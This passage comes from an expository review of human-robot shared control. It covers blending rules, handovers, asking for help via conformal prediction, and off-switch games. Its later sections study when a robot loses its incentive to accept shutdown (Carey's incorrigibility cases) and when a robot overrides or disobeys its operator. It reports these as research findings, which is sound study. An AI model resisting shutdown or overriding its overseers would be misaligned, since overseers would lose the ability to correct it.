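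A 2015 study compared hindsight optimisation with distance-based blending. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to make a physical robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation and gave significantly less input. Yet they tended to prefer blending and felt more in control with it. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation). The preference wasn't statistically significant, but it surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that people would trade control for speed. Those who preferred blending often steered against the robot's help, while some who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the task and only corrected it.

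A small study covers few arrangements of objects. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) searched for failures automatically. They simulated a person steering a robot towards one of two bottles, varied the bottles' positions and the steering errors, and kept the slowest trial for each combination of error and distance between the bottles. Very noisy steering led the robot to the wrong bottle, as expected. But when one bottle stood behind the other, the robot sometimes never reached the right one, even with nearly perfect steering. They traced the failures to details of the published software and reproduced some of them on a physical robot.

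Choosing a single action can prevent the left-right collision only if hitting the child carries a penalty. In the 2015 study, the penalty depended on the distance to the target and on how far the robot departed from the person's command. It didn't include collisions, although Javdani and colleagues suggested adding them.

### Keeping the alternatives apart

Robot Trajectron V2, the system that Song and colleagues built for steering mobile robots, deals with both problems. A neural network first proposes several manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Each comes with a probability and a bell curve of likely velocities. When the person gives a command u, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the manoeuvres that fit it. The system then combines the command with each manoeuvre separately:

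new velocity = m + K(u − m)

Here m is the manoeuvre's average velocity, and K is the manoeuvre's variance divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in the person's controls. K works like α within one manoeuvre, so noisier controls give the person less influence.

In the example of the child, suppose the two manoeuvres have sideways velocities of −1 (left) and 1 (right), each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the person steers at −0.8. That command is more than ten million times as likely under the left manoeuvre as under the right one, so the right one gets almost no weight. If the noise in the controls also has a standard deviation of 0.3, K is 0.5 and the robot goes left at −0.9. Averaging the person's command with the right-hand manoeuvre would have given 0.1, which is almost straight ahead.

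The system also multiplies the score of each possible path by 1 if the path is clear and by 0 if it hits an obstacle, however strongly the network favours it. When the robot navigated by itself in 100 simulated runs, adding this rule cut collisions from 6% to none.

Song and colleagues then asked 26 novices to drive a virtual robot past obstacles with a keyboard, in 20 trials per method. They compared their system with direct control and with a version of hindsight optimisation in which obstacles repelled the robot:

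| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Hindsight optimisation with repulsion | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Robot Trajectron V2 | 97.3% | 0% | 2.7% |

The second method did no better than having no help, partly because the repulsion made the robot bounce around in narrow passages and people overcorrected. This is weak evidence against hindsight optimisation, since Song and colleagues built this version of a rival method and the repulsion caused much of the trouble. Their own system had no collisions in about 520 trials, so its true collision rate for such tasks is probably below 0.6%. But the obstacles never moved and the system had their exact positions, which a kitchen robot would not have for a crawling child.

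People's sense of safety didn't match how often they crashed. They felt much less safe with the repelling robot than when driving alone, although they crashed about equally often. They also didn't rate Robot Trajectron V2 as significantly safer than driving alone, although it eliminated the crashes. Song and colleagues explain that participants felt unsafe when they couldn't predict what the robot would do. Some complained that the repelling robot seemed to have a mind of its own, and a participant had said much the same of hindsight optimisation ten years earlier. Designers therefore can't use a satisfaction survey as evidence that an arbitration rule prevents harm.

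The 2.7% of trials that went unfinished failed because the robot needlessly overrode the human. In some, the system stopped people from going around an obstacle the other way. In others, it was overconfident about the wrong goal and held the robot near it. Song and colleagues blame the training data, which came from a route-planning program instead of human drivers. That suggests designers could keep the hard rule against collisions but give less weight to the network's guesses about the person's route.

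The system also raised the success rate of two monkeys that steered with brain implants, from 42.0% to 71.5%. In this test, the robot took full control for three steps, about 0.15 seconds, whenever a command would have caused a collision. A brain implant is a much noisier control than a keyboard, so the robot's help makes more difference.

### Sharing control with a pretrained robot

Robots can now follow written instructions without a list of goals. They use a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These policies often fail in unfamiliar settings, so researchers have begun to blend them with human steering. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested three ways of doing so with a policy called π0.5, which they used without retraining. The robot has full control while the person leaves the joystick alone.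 When the person steers, the human's share depends on the method:

- **Takeover:** α = 1, so the person overrides the robot completely.
- **Equal blending:** α = 0.5.
- **Agreement-based blending:** α = 1 / (1 + e^(6c)), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two commands.

Zhou and colleagues define α as the robot's share, so these formulas, which give the person's share, equal 1 minus theirs. Agreement-based blending gives the person control when they clearly disagree with the robot. The person's share is 0.2% if both commands point the same way, 50% if they are at right angles, and 99.8% if they are opposite.

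Fourteen people used the methods in simulation and 13 of them on a physical arm, for tasks such as stacking cups. They rated their workload from 0 to 100:

| Method | Success, simulation | Success, physical arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
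| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based blending | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

A robot that almost always failed by itself still made people much more successful. Equal blending didn't help in simulation, probably because one task required people to steer against the robot for a long time, and equal and opposite commands cancel out. People working alone scored low partly because they had 30 or 50 seconds per attempt and watched through cameras. On a separate set of simulated tasks, an experienced operator succeeded 98.8% of the time alone and 92.6–97.4% of the time with help, but the help let that operator work faster and steer less.

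A man with quadriplegia who had long experience with robot arms finished tasks on the physical arm 15.5% faster with shared control than when steering alone, and he succeeded equally often either way. He still ranked steering alone first and found it less work.

None of the three methods estimates danger. Agreement-based blending fails in the case of the child because the person's diagonal to the left and the robot's diagonal to the right are at right angles, so the person's share is 50% and the pan goes straight ahead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of blending can run objects into obstacles in this way. Takeover avoids the problem because it never averages the two commands, but it also treats a person's silence as permission, even if they have looked away.

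### Confidence in the robot's own ability

A robot may be certain what the person wants and still be bad at doing it. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, use two separate confidence scores. For intent, a vision-language model scores five possible instructions from camera images. For capability, the robot's policy generates four possible movements from the same images. If these are smooth and close together, capability confidence is high. With I for intent confidence, C for capability confidence and D for disagreement between the commands, all from 0 to 1, the robot's share is:

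1 − α = σ(5(I × C − 0.4) − D)

σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. With I at 0.9, C at 0.8 and no disagreement, the robot's share is 83%. If C falls to 0.2 while the robot's confidence about what the person wants stays the same, the robot's share falls to 25%.

Twelve people used a small physical arm to place and stack objects, with 48 trials per method. They succeeded in 92% of trials with the full rule, 83% when steering alone, 44% when the rule ignored the limits of the robot's capability, and 10% with fixed equal shares of control. The full rule's advantage over steering alone is only four trials, and practice may explain it because everyone steered alone first. The evidence is much stronger that help which ignored the robot's limits was far worse than no help (44% against 83%).

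Differences in method may explain the gap between the 10% that Du and colleagues found for equal shares and the 64.3% that Zhou and colleagues found on their physical arm. Zhou and colleagues' robot gets full control whenever the person lets go, while Du and colleagues always keep the shares at half, so their robot can never complete a movement at full strength by itself. Du and colleagues also used a smaller policy.

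The intent scores were underconfident at first, with an average gap of 39.7 percentage points between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Rescaling reduced the gap to 7.6 points. A Bayesian filter then combined successive scores, which cut wrong switches between intents from 3.8% to 1.1%, but its output was overconfident and the gap widened to 17.3 points. This is probably because successive camera images are nearly identical, so the filter counts much the same evidence repeatedly. The robot's share of control rises with confidence, so an overconfident filter gives the robot more control than it should have.

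A more serious limitation is that capability confidence measures consistency instead of correctness. If all four of the policy's movements carry the pan over the child along the same smooth path, the score is high. The formula also gives disagreement little weight. If I and C are both 1 and the person steers in exactly the opposite direction, the robot still keeps σ(3 − 1), or 88%, of the control, which leaves only 12% to someone trying to pull the pan away from the child.

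*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun et al., 2026) blends human and robot commands to collect corrections for training robots. Its formula includes how hard the person pushes the controls, so the person can always override the robot by pushing hard enough. With full agreement and full confidence, the robot's share of the command is 91% when the person pushes at a fifth of the maximum force. At maximum force, it falls below 0.01% within a fraction of a second. This is far better if the robot is heading for a child and the person is trying to steer away, but far worse if the person is the one steering toward the child.

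### Adding harm to the calculation

These systems mostly try to complete tasks quickly and with little effort from the person. Inferring the person's goal, even perfectly, doesn't establish whether the goal is acceptable. If someone is steering a knife towards a toy basket, a robot that gives more help as it becomes more confident about the goal will deliver the knife sooner. Using the same inferences to disobey people raises a separate question about who should make the final decision, but arbitration must at least account for harm to others.

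One way is to add it to the expected cost:

expected cost = Σ P(g) × Q(a, g) + P(harm | a) × H

H is the penalty for the harm. Suppose the direct route to the table takes 10 seconds with a 2% risk of burning the child, and a detour takes 16 seconds with a 0.1% risk. Each second adds a penalty of 1, and a burn adds 1,000. Without the harm term, the robot takes the direct route. With it, the expected penalty is 10 + 20 = 30 for the direct route and 16 + 1 = 17 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. The harm term doesn't depend on the person's goal, because the child would be burned just as badly whatever the person wanted. Becoming more certain about the goal therefore can't make the direct route safer.

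Other terms can still outweigh the penalty. To respect the person's control, Javdani and colleagues' robot assigns a cost to departing from their command. If the person pushes hard towards the direct route and that cost reaches 20, the detour's total cost is 37 and the robot takes the pan past the child, who faces a 2% risk of a burn without having agreed to it.

To prevent the trade, the robot discards every action whose risk to a bystander exceeds a hard limit, say 1%, before it compares costs. Robot Trajectron V2 does this for predicted collisions by multiplying their scores by zero. The limit should always let the person pull the pan away from the child, however confident the robot is, but should not let them push it over her.

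The risk limit must apply to the whole trip rather than to each decision separately. A robot that decides ten times a second makes 50 decisions in five seconds, and if each could carry an independent 1% risk, the total could reach 39%. The limit also depends on a sound risk estimate.

Designers also have to decide what the robot should do when every action exceeds the risk limit. If the child crawls under the pan, then moving on, stopping and backing away may all carry more than a 1% risk. A robot that discards forbidden actions would have none left. The robot should instead take the action with the lowest expected harm, and ignore speed and the person's preferred route until some action is within the limit again.

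## Handing control over and taking it back

Many robots and vehicles pass all control from one party to the other instead of blending their commands, so alpha jumps between 0 and 1. This avoids averaging two safe commands into a harmful one, but the transfer creates other risks.

Transferring control takes time. If a driver who has been reading needs three seconds to look up and understand the road, a car at 70 mph travels more than 90 metres before they can respond. The driver may not react at all. *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over* (Narayanan, 2019) describes a crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a safety barrier and its driver did nothing to avoid it. The US National Transportation Safety Board later concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

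On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 3 car lets the driver stop watching the road but relies on them to take over when asked, while a level 4 car can manage without them if they ignore the request. A kitchen robot that asks someone with wet hands to take a pan of hot oil needs the same kind of fallback, such as putting the pan down out of a child's reach.

Deciding when to give control back to the human is separate from deciding to take it. Once the robot has taken over, the situation may look safe because the danger has passed, or only because the robot is in control.

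### When a car should take the wheel

Narayanan simulated a car that decides when to take control from its driver on a highway. Three sensors measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's position in its lane, and its speed. The distance and lane readings go up to 10, and higher numbers mean more danger. Fuzzy logic, which *ff4ERA* also uses, converts each reading into a degree of low risk and a degree of high risk. For speed, the degree of high risk rises linearly from 0 at 40 mph to 1 at 80 mph, so at 70 mph it is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75.

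The readings go to two separate reasoners. One evaluates whether taking control is right, meaning that the car has a duty to do it, and the other evaluates whether it is good, taking into account the effect on the driver's autonomy. Each reasoner has two rules. If all three readings are low risk, taking control is wrong (or bad), and if all three are high risk, it is right (or good). The least extreme reading sets the strength of the conclusion. With distance and lane at 9 and a speed of 70 mph, taking control is both right and good to degree 0.75.

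A final controller combines the two judgements into a score from 1 to 10. The driver keeps control if the score is below 5, and the car takes control if it is 6 or higher. Narayanan calls scores in between a grey state.

Suppose the judgements disagree because the driver is deliberately swerving around an obstacle. Taking control scores 8 for rightness but only 3 for goodness, which gives a controller score of about 5.2 with the published settings. Swapping the two scores gives about 5.8. Both results are grey, and Narayanan assigns no action to that state. The driver would presumably keep control by default, so the car would defer even though no rule requires it to.

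In the simulation, though, the two reasoners could never disagree, because they received the same readings, used the same definitions of low and high risk, and had matching rules. None of the inputs described the driver, so the reasoner for autonomy could not tell a deliberate swerve from a sleeping driver's drift. The grey states came from mixed readings, which triggered no rule and left both judgements at a neutral 5.5. One example is a car doing 70 mph right behind another vehicle but in the middle of its lane, a situation automatic emergency braking is designed for.

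Narayanan then used a rule-learning program to summarise 308 samples from the simulation. Under the learned rules, the car should take control when the distance reading is at least 5, the lane reading is at least 8 and the speed is above 66 mph. The rules classified every sample correctly, but the correct answers came from the reasoner itself, so this shows only that the rules reproduce the reasoner's decisions, whether or not those decisions are sound.

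Under the same rules, the car may return control to the human once the readings are back to low risk. But if the driver has fallen asleep and the car has slowed down and centred itself in the lane, all three readings will be low because the car is driving. Returning control to the sleeping driver would recreate the danger within seconds. The car should first check that the driver is awake, has their hands on the wheel and has confirmed that they are ready. If any check fails, the car should keep control and stop somewhere safe.

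### Putting a price on each transfer

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) weighs the benefit of each transfer of control against its cost. In its framework, Flip-Team, either the human or the robot has full control at each time step. Control passes from the human to the robot only when both agree. The human can take control from the robot without its agreement, but this works only with probability p, the human's override propensity. Switching has a cost h for the human, which includes the effort of redirecting attention, and a cost a for the robot.

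Let V(human) and V(robot) be the expected future costs with each party in control. While the robot is in control, there are three sensible options:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The robot keeps control | V(robot) |
| The human overrides the robot | p V(human) + (1 − p) V(robot) + h |
| Both agree to a handover | V(human) + h + a |

Let D = V(robot) − V(human), the amount saved by having the human in control. Overriding is better than leaving the robot in control if pD is at least h. It is better than an agreed handover if (1 − p)D is at most a. Both conditions hold only if:

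h/p ≤ D ≤ a/(1 − p)

This range exists only if h/p is no greater than a/(1 − p), which rearranges to:

p ≥ h/(h + a)

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the critical value of p is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If p is 0.7, overriding is the best option when D is between 0.43 and 0.67. If p is 0.5, overriding is never the best option, because D would have to be both at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. In practice, if a supervisor is unlikely to step in unprompted, the robot should ask them to take over instead of waiting for them to notice.

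The published rule doesn't compare an agreed handover with leaving the robot in control. If p is 0.3 and D is 0.4, for example, it requires a handover that causes a loss of 0.5 to avoid a loss of 0.4. Designers can fix this by requiring D to exceed h + a before any agreed handover.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the framework on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, which had to descend to a target altitude. The simulated human corrected errors faster than the automation, but at a higher cost. They set p to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the descent and 0.4 near the end, and averaged the costs over 1,000 random starting states:

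| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Error threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was therefore 6% lower than that of constant human control and 11% lower than that of constant automation. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which the results don't support. The paper also describes the human overriding the robot in the early phase of the test, although p was then 0.3, well below the critical value.

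The error-threshold rule gave the human control when the drone's error rose above 1 and took it back when the error fell below 1. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that such a rule causes unnecessary transitions, but it switched about half as often as Flip-Team, so frequent switching can't explain its much higher total cost. Bad timing might, because switching costs in this model grow with the square of the error, and the rule hands control to the human when the error is large. Failed takeover attempts might also contribute, since each adds a cost of h without counting as a switch. The paper doesn't break down the total cost, so neither explanation is certain. The rule is also a weak baseline because it uses a single cut-off, with no gap between taking over and handing back.

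The test provides little evidence about real supervisors. A simple control formula stood in for the human, and Flip-Team was given p in advance. The descent lasted three seconds, and each transfer took effect within a tenth of a second. A person who needed one second to react would miss a third of the task. The model includes a penalty for the effort of taking over, but no delay.

It also assumes that an agreed handover always works, so someone with a p of 0.1, perhaps because they are half asleep, would still be certain to take control if the robot asked. A real robot has to plan for the possibility that the person doesn't respond.

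Banik and Hovakimyan's companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), shows that overriding may not be worthwhile even when p exceeds the critical value, because D must also fall within the permitted range. In one simulated system with a critical value of 0.64, overriding became worthwhile only when p reached about 0.68. In a simulation of a car keeping to its lane, Flip-Team's worst-case cost was 18.7% lower than with constant automation but only about 1% lower than with constant human control. Most of the gain over constant automation came from the simulated human being the better driver.

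### Measuring override propensity

A robot that uses Flip-Team outside a simulation has to estimate p. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating it for each point in a task by dividing the number of past runs in which the human took over at that point by the number in which the robot was in control and had not offered to hand over.

That measures how often people intervene, not how reliably they intervene when they should. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake at a certain point in 10 out of 100 runs, and its supervisor catches nine of them. The supervisor's propensity to override when it matters is 0.9, but the formula gives 0.09, and it would give an even lower value for an equally attentive supervisor of a better robot. The framework would then advise the designer to alert the supervisor or make switching easier, although the supervisor is already doing an excellent job.

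A useful estimate would count only the occasions when someone needed to intervene. Designers could identify these occasions in recordings, or create them by staging harmless mistakes and timing how long people take to respond. Staged mistakes would also help designers assess supervisors of very reliable robots, who otherwise have almost nothing to correct.

The main paper defines p as the likelihood that the human exercises their authority, while the companion paper defines it as the chance that an attempt succeeds once the human has decided to act. The formulas are the same, but a low p needs a different remedy in each case. An alarm may help a distracted supervisor, but it does not help an attentive one whose button responds too slowly.

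Flip-Team also assumes that the human and the robot want the same thing. It determines which of them is better placed to act, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement over whether the pan should go past the child. *Flip Co-op* (2025), its predecessor, extended the method to people and machines whose aims partly differ.

### Asking when more than one action is plausible

A robot can often keep control if someone answers a question. With Derner's decision gate, the robot asks when the expected penalties favour asking, but those penalties depend on probabilities that may be badly calibrated. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, lets a robot choose when to ask without relying on well-calibrated probabilities, provided it has past cases with known answers.

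Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to build KnowNo, an early and influential system of this kind. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each option a probability. The rest of the method works as follows:

1. For each past case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct option from 1. The result is high when the model was badly wrong.
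2. Choose an acceptable error rate, ε. With n past cases, sort their scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new command, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person.

Suppose a kitchen robot has nine past cases, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90. For an error rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.70, and the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Someone tells it to put the pan on the table. The model gives a probability of 0.55 to the left end, 0.35 to the right end and less than 0.10 to anything else. Two options remain, so the robot asks which end. If the model instead gave 0.84 to one option and 0.12 to the next, only one would remain and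 the robot would act.

At an error rate of 10%, q rises to 0.90 and the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.10, so it would ask in both cases. At 5%, the formula requires a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the robot has to keep every option and always ask. It would need at least 19 past cases to guarantee an error rate of 5% and still be able to act alone.

The guarantee is that:

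P(the correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee holds because, if the new case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among the nine old scores, so it has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest. The model's probabilities don't need to be accurate. If the model was often confident and wrong in the past cases, their scores would be high, which would make the sets larger and the robot more likely to ask. The neuro-symbolic governor had no such correction for its overconfidence.

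The guarantee holds on average across all commands, not for each type of command. If one command in 20 involves hot oil, a robot could get all of those wrong and everything else right, and still meet a 5% error rate. Designers could calibrate dangerous commands separately, but they would need enough labelled examples of each kind. The method also protects bystanders only if the person who labelled the past cases took their safety into account. If that person recorded whatever the user wanted, a clear order to carry the oil past the child leaves one option in the set, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

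### How well asking has worked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a physical arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, some of which the robot didn't know. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked for help. But it asked for help in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule that added up the model's probabilities, the robot had to ask in every trial to reach 72%. KnowNo's success rate was consistent with its target, given only 50 trials, but someone still had to be available for nearly every task.

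In an office kitchen, a mobile robot had a target of choosing the right plan in 85% of trials. It did so in 87%, but it completed the task in only 76% and asked for help in 67%. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, so dropping an object doesn't count as an error. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees task success only if the robot can execute the plan and the person answers correctly. A supervisor who is asked a question in nearly every task may start approving the first option offered.

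Newer methods address execution. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the robot generates several possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model then chooses among descriptions of those outcomes and a "none of the above" option. If one outcome remains after calibration, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. The method thus separates cases that need only a short question from those that need a transfer of control, which is much more demanding. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement over uncalibrated methods when instructions were ambiguous.

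A robot can also respond to uncertainty without asking a person for help. *CovNav* (2026), a navigation method, uses conformal prediction to decide when a language model should switch from a quick answer to slower reasoning. Slower reasoning may help a robot find a room, but it won't reveal a person's preferences, such as which end of the table they prefer.

Other designs instead limit how often a robot fails to ask for help when it needs it. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains robots to recognise when they need help and includes, for comparison, a conformal method that aims to miss at most 20% of those moments. This limit doesn't cover unnecessary requests, so a robot that asked constantly would also meet it.

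### When the new home differs from the old ones

All of these guarantees require the robot's new cases to resemble its calibration data. Specifically, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. The guarantees therefore don't apply when a robot calibrated in homes without children encounters a child sitting by the stove.

The assumption is less safe for tasks with several steps, even in a familiar home, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Errors also add up over a task, so KnowNo calibrates whole plans by their least confident step. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) does something similar for robots that follow spoken or written directions through a building. It takes the worst score from each past route and loosens the cut-off at steps where the robot has no strong preference.

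When Feliren and colleagues randomly divided routes from the same buildings into calibration and test sets, the average share of fully covered routes came within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they tested the method in buildings the robot had not seen, as every new customer's home would be for a household robot, the share fell below the target. The average coverage of individual steps still met every target, so a designer who checked only single steps would have missed the problem.

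One response is to make the sets larger. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how this preserves the guarantee if designers can put a limit on how far the new conditions differ from the old ones. But larger sets make the robot ask more questions, and nobody knows in advance how different the next kitchen will be. Collecting examples in the home itself, as Ren and colleagues envisage, seems more reliable. Labelling their 400 single-step examples took about an hour and a half, which a customer might accept once, but probably not after every change to the household.

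Learning also makes old calibration data less relevant. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a guarantee may fail when an updated control policy changes the situations the system encounters. A robot that learns from each intervention should therefore recalibrate before relying on the same error rate again.

People take time to answer, however well the robot is calibrated. While the pan is on the stove with the burner off, the robot can wait a minute for a reply. Once it is carrying the oil, it should ask only if it can hold a safe position while it waits, and it should already have chosen somewhere to put the pan if nobody replies.

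## Who has the last word

A robot that asks a question still needs a rule for answers it disagrees with. If the adult replies that the pan should go past the child anyway, the robot must defer to the adult or override them. Game theorists study when a robot designed to serve people would let them stop it. Engineers and lawmakers decide in advance who may stop a robot and who may order it to go ahead.

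### Why a robot might accept a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the simplest argument for deference. A robot is considering an action and aims to maximise the value to a person, but only the person knows how much the action is worth to them. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off.

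Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average. If the robot defers, a rational person approves the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot believes the action could be either good or bad. The veto is valuable because the person blocks only bad actions. A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, would block good actions too, so the robot would gain nothing by allowing it.

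People make mistakes, of course. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, then:

value of deferring = 0.7 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 6 × e = 2.8 − 4.6e

This stays above 1.0 until e reaches about 0.39, so the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time. A more confident robot should be much less tolerant:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defer if e is below |
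|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 − 4.6e | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 3.8 − 4.1e | 0.07 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 − 4.0e | Never |

Overconfidence therefore makes a robot hard to correct. Suppose the person errs 20% of the time, and the robot believes that an action has a 95% chance of being good, when the real chance is 70%. The robot acts because it expects 3.5 from acting and 2.98 from deferring. The true expected values are 1.0 and 1.88, so it should have deferred. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excessive doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

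The single error rate doesn't show whether a supervisor tends to approve or veto wrongly. If the supervisor approves everything, deferring is worth 1.0, the same as acting without them, and the time spent asking is wasted. Deferring to someone who vetoes everything is worth 0. A tired supervisor who clicks "yes" to every request therefore gives no protection, although the robot appears to be deferring.

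Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more detailed model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. That suits a person who understands the stakes, but an adult who hasn't noticed the child will approve the trip however bad the burn would be. They illustrate misplaced deference with a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

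The game also includes only one person, and the robot maximises the value to that person. If the adult cared little about the child's safety, the robot would accept the adult's approval as proof that the trip was worthwhile. If the robot also counted harm to the child, the adult's answer would be only partial evidence of what it should do.

### Disobeying an order to serve the person

Literal obedience can also fail the person who gives the order. If an owner has told a robot 19 times to put hot pans on the stone worktop and then tells it to put one on a plastic tray, the last order is probably a slip. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's preferences from all their orders and does what it thinks they would want.

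They proved that if the second robot's model of the person is correct and it makes the best use of the evidence, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. It does better unless the person always gives the best order. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though it takes longer to learn from their orders.

Whether a robot does better by sometimes disobeying depends on its model of what the person wants. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, each order told the robot to take one of ten actions, which differed in ten features. When the robot's model left out some of the features that mattered to the person, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. When the model instead included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often and still did better than the one that always obeyed.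 Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot a model with too many features rather than too few.

The kitchen example shows why missing features are dangerous. Suppose the robot assumes that its owner cares only about speed and cleanliness, and the owner orders it to take the long way round the table. The long way is slower and no cleaner, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes the short route, past the child. The owner had seen the child and wanted the robot to avoid her, but the robot's model didn't include her safety.

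Milli and colleagues propose a test for such gaps. The robot obeys its first ten orders even if it disagrees with them. After each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether, given those preferences, it would have chosen the same action. The two should nearly always match, because some set of preferences can explain almost any single order. If they often don't, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this improved the results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were. Zurek and colleagues' confidence rule returns control to the person for a similar reason.

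The test can't detect a feature that played no part in the first ten orders. If no child visited during those orders, the robot would pass and might still override the owner the first time one did. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience for now. That is good advice when the person giving the order would suffer from a mistake, but much less so when a child would.

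### When the incentive to defer disappears

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) later showed that the argument for deference can fail. Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the model of human values removes the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems whose obedience to shutdown depends on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly. On a physical robot, that module could be a stop circuit that works independently of the robot's estimates.

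A robot can also misunderstand the answer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant that is 90% sure its user will like an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant confuses "yes" and "no" with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so even a 2% chance of mishearing makes asking the worse option. A noisy kitchen can garble speech, which is a good reason to give people a physical stop button.

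Neth also argues that some reasonable decision rules would lead an agent to avoid information. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Neth acknowledges that current AI architectures have nothing that obviously corresponds to such rules. Likewise, the original theorem describes an ideal agent, so it is weak evidence about how a robot run by a neural network will behave.

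Even ideal agents defer reliably only under demanding conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about their preferences. The paper warns against building robots on models that ignore uncertainty. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that guarantee a preference-learning agent will shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. The kitchen robot fails the second condition if the adult can see the child and the robot can't.

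### Private information on either side

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when the person and the machine each know something that the other doesn't. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely:

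| User's system | Value of running older code | Value of running newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. The user should then refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average value over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best joint policy therefore has the assistant run the code without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational.

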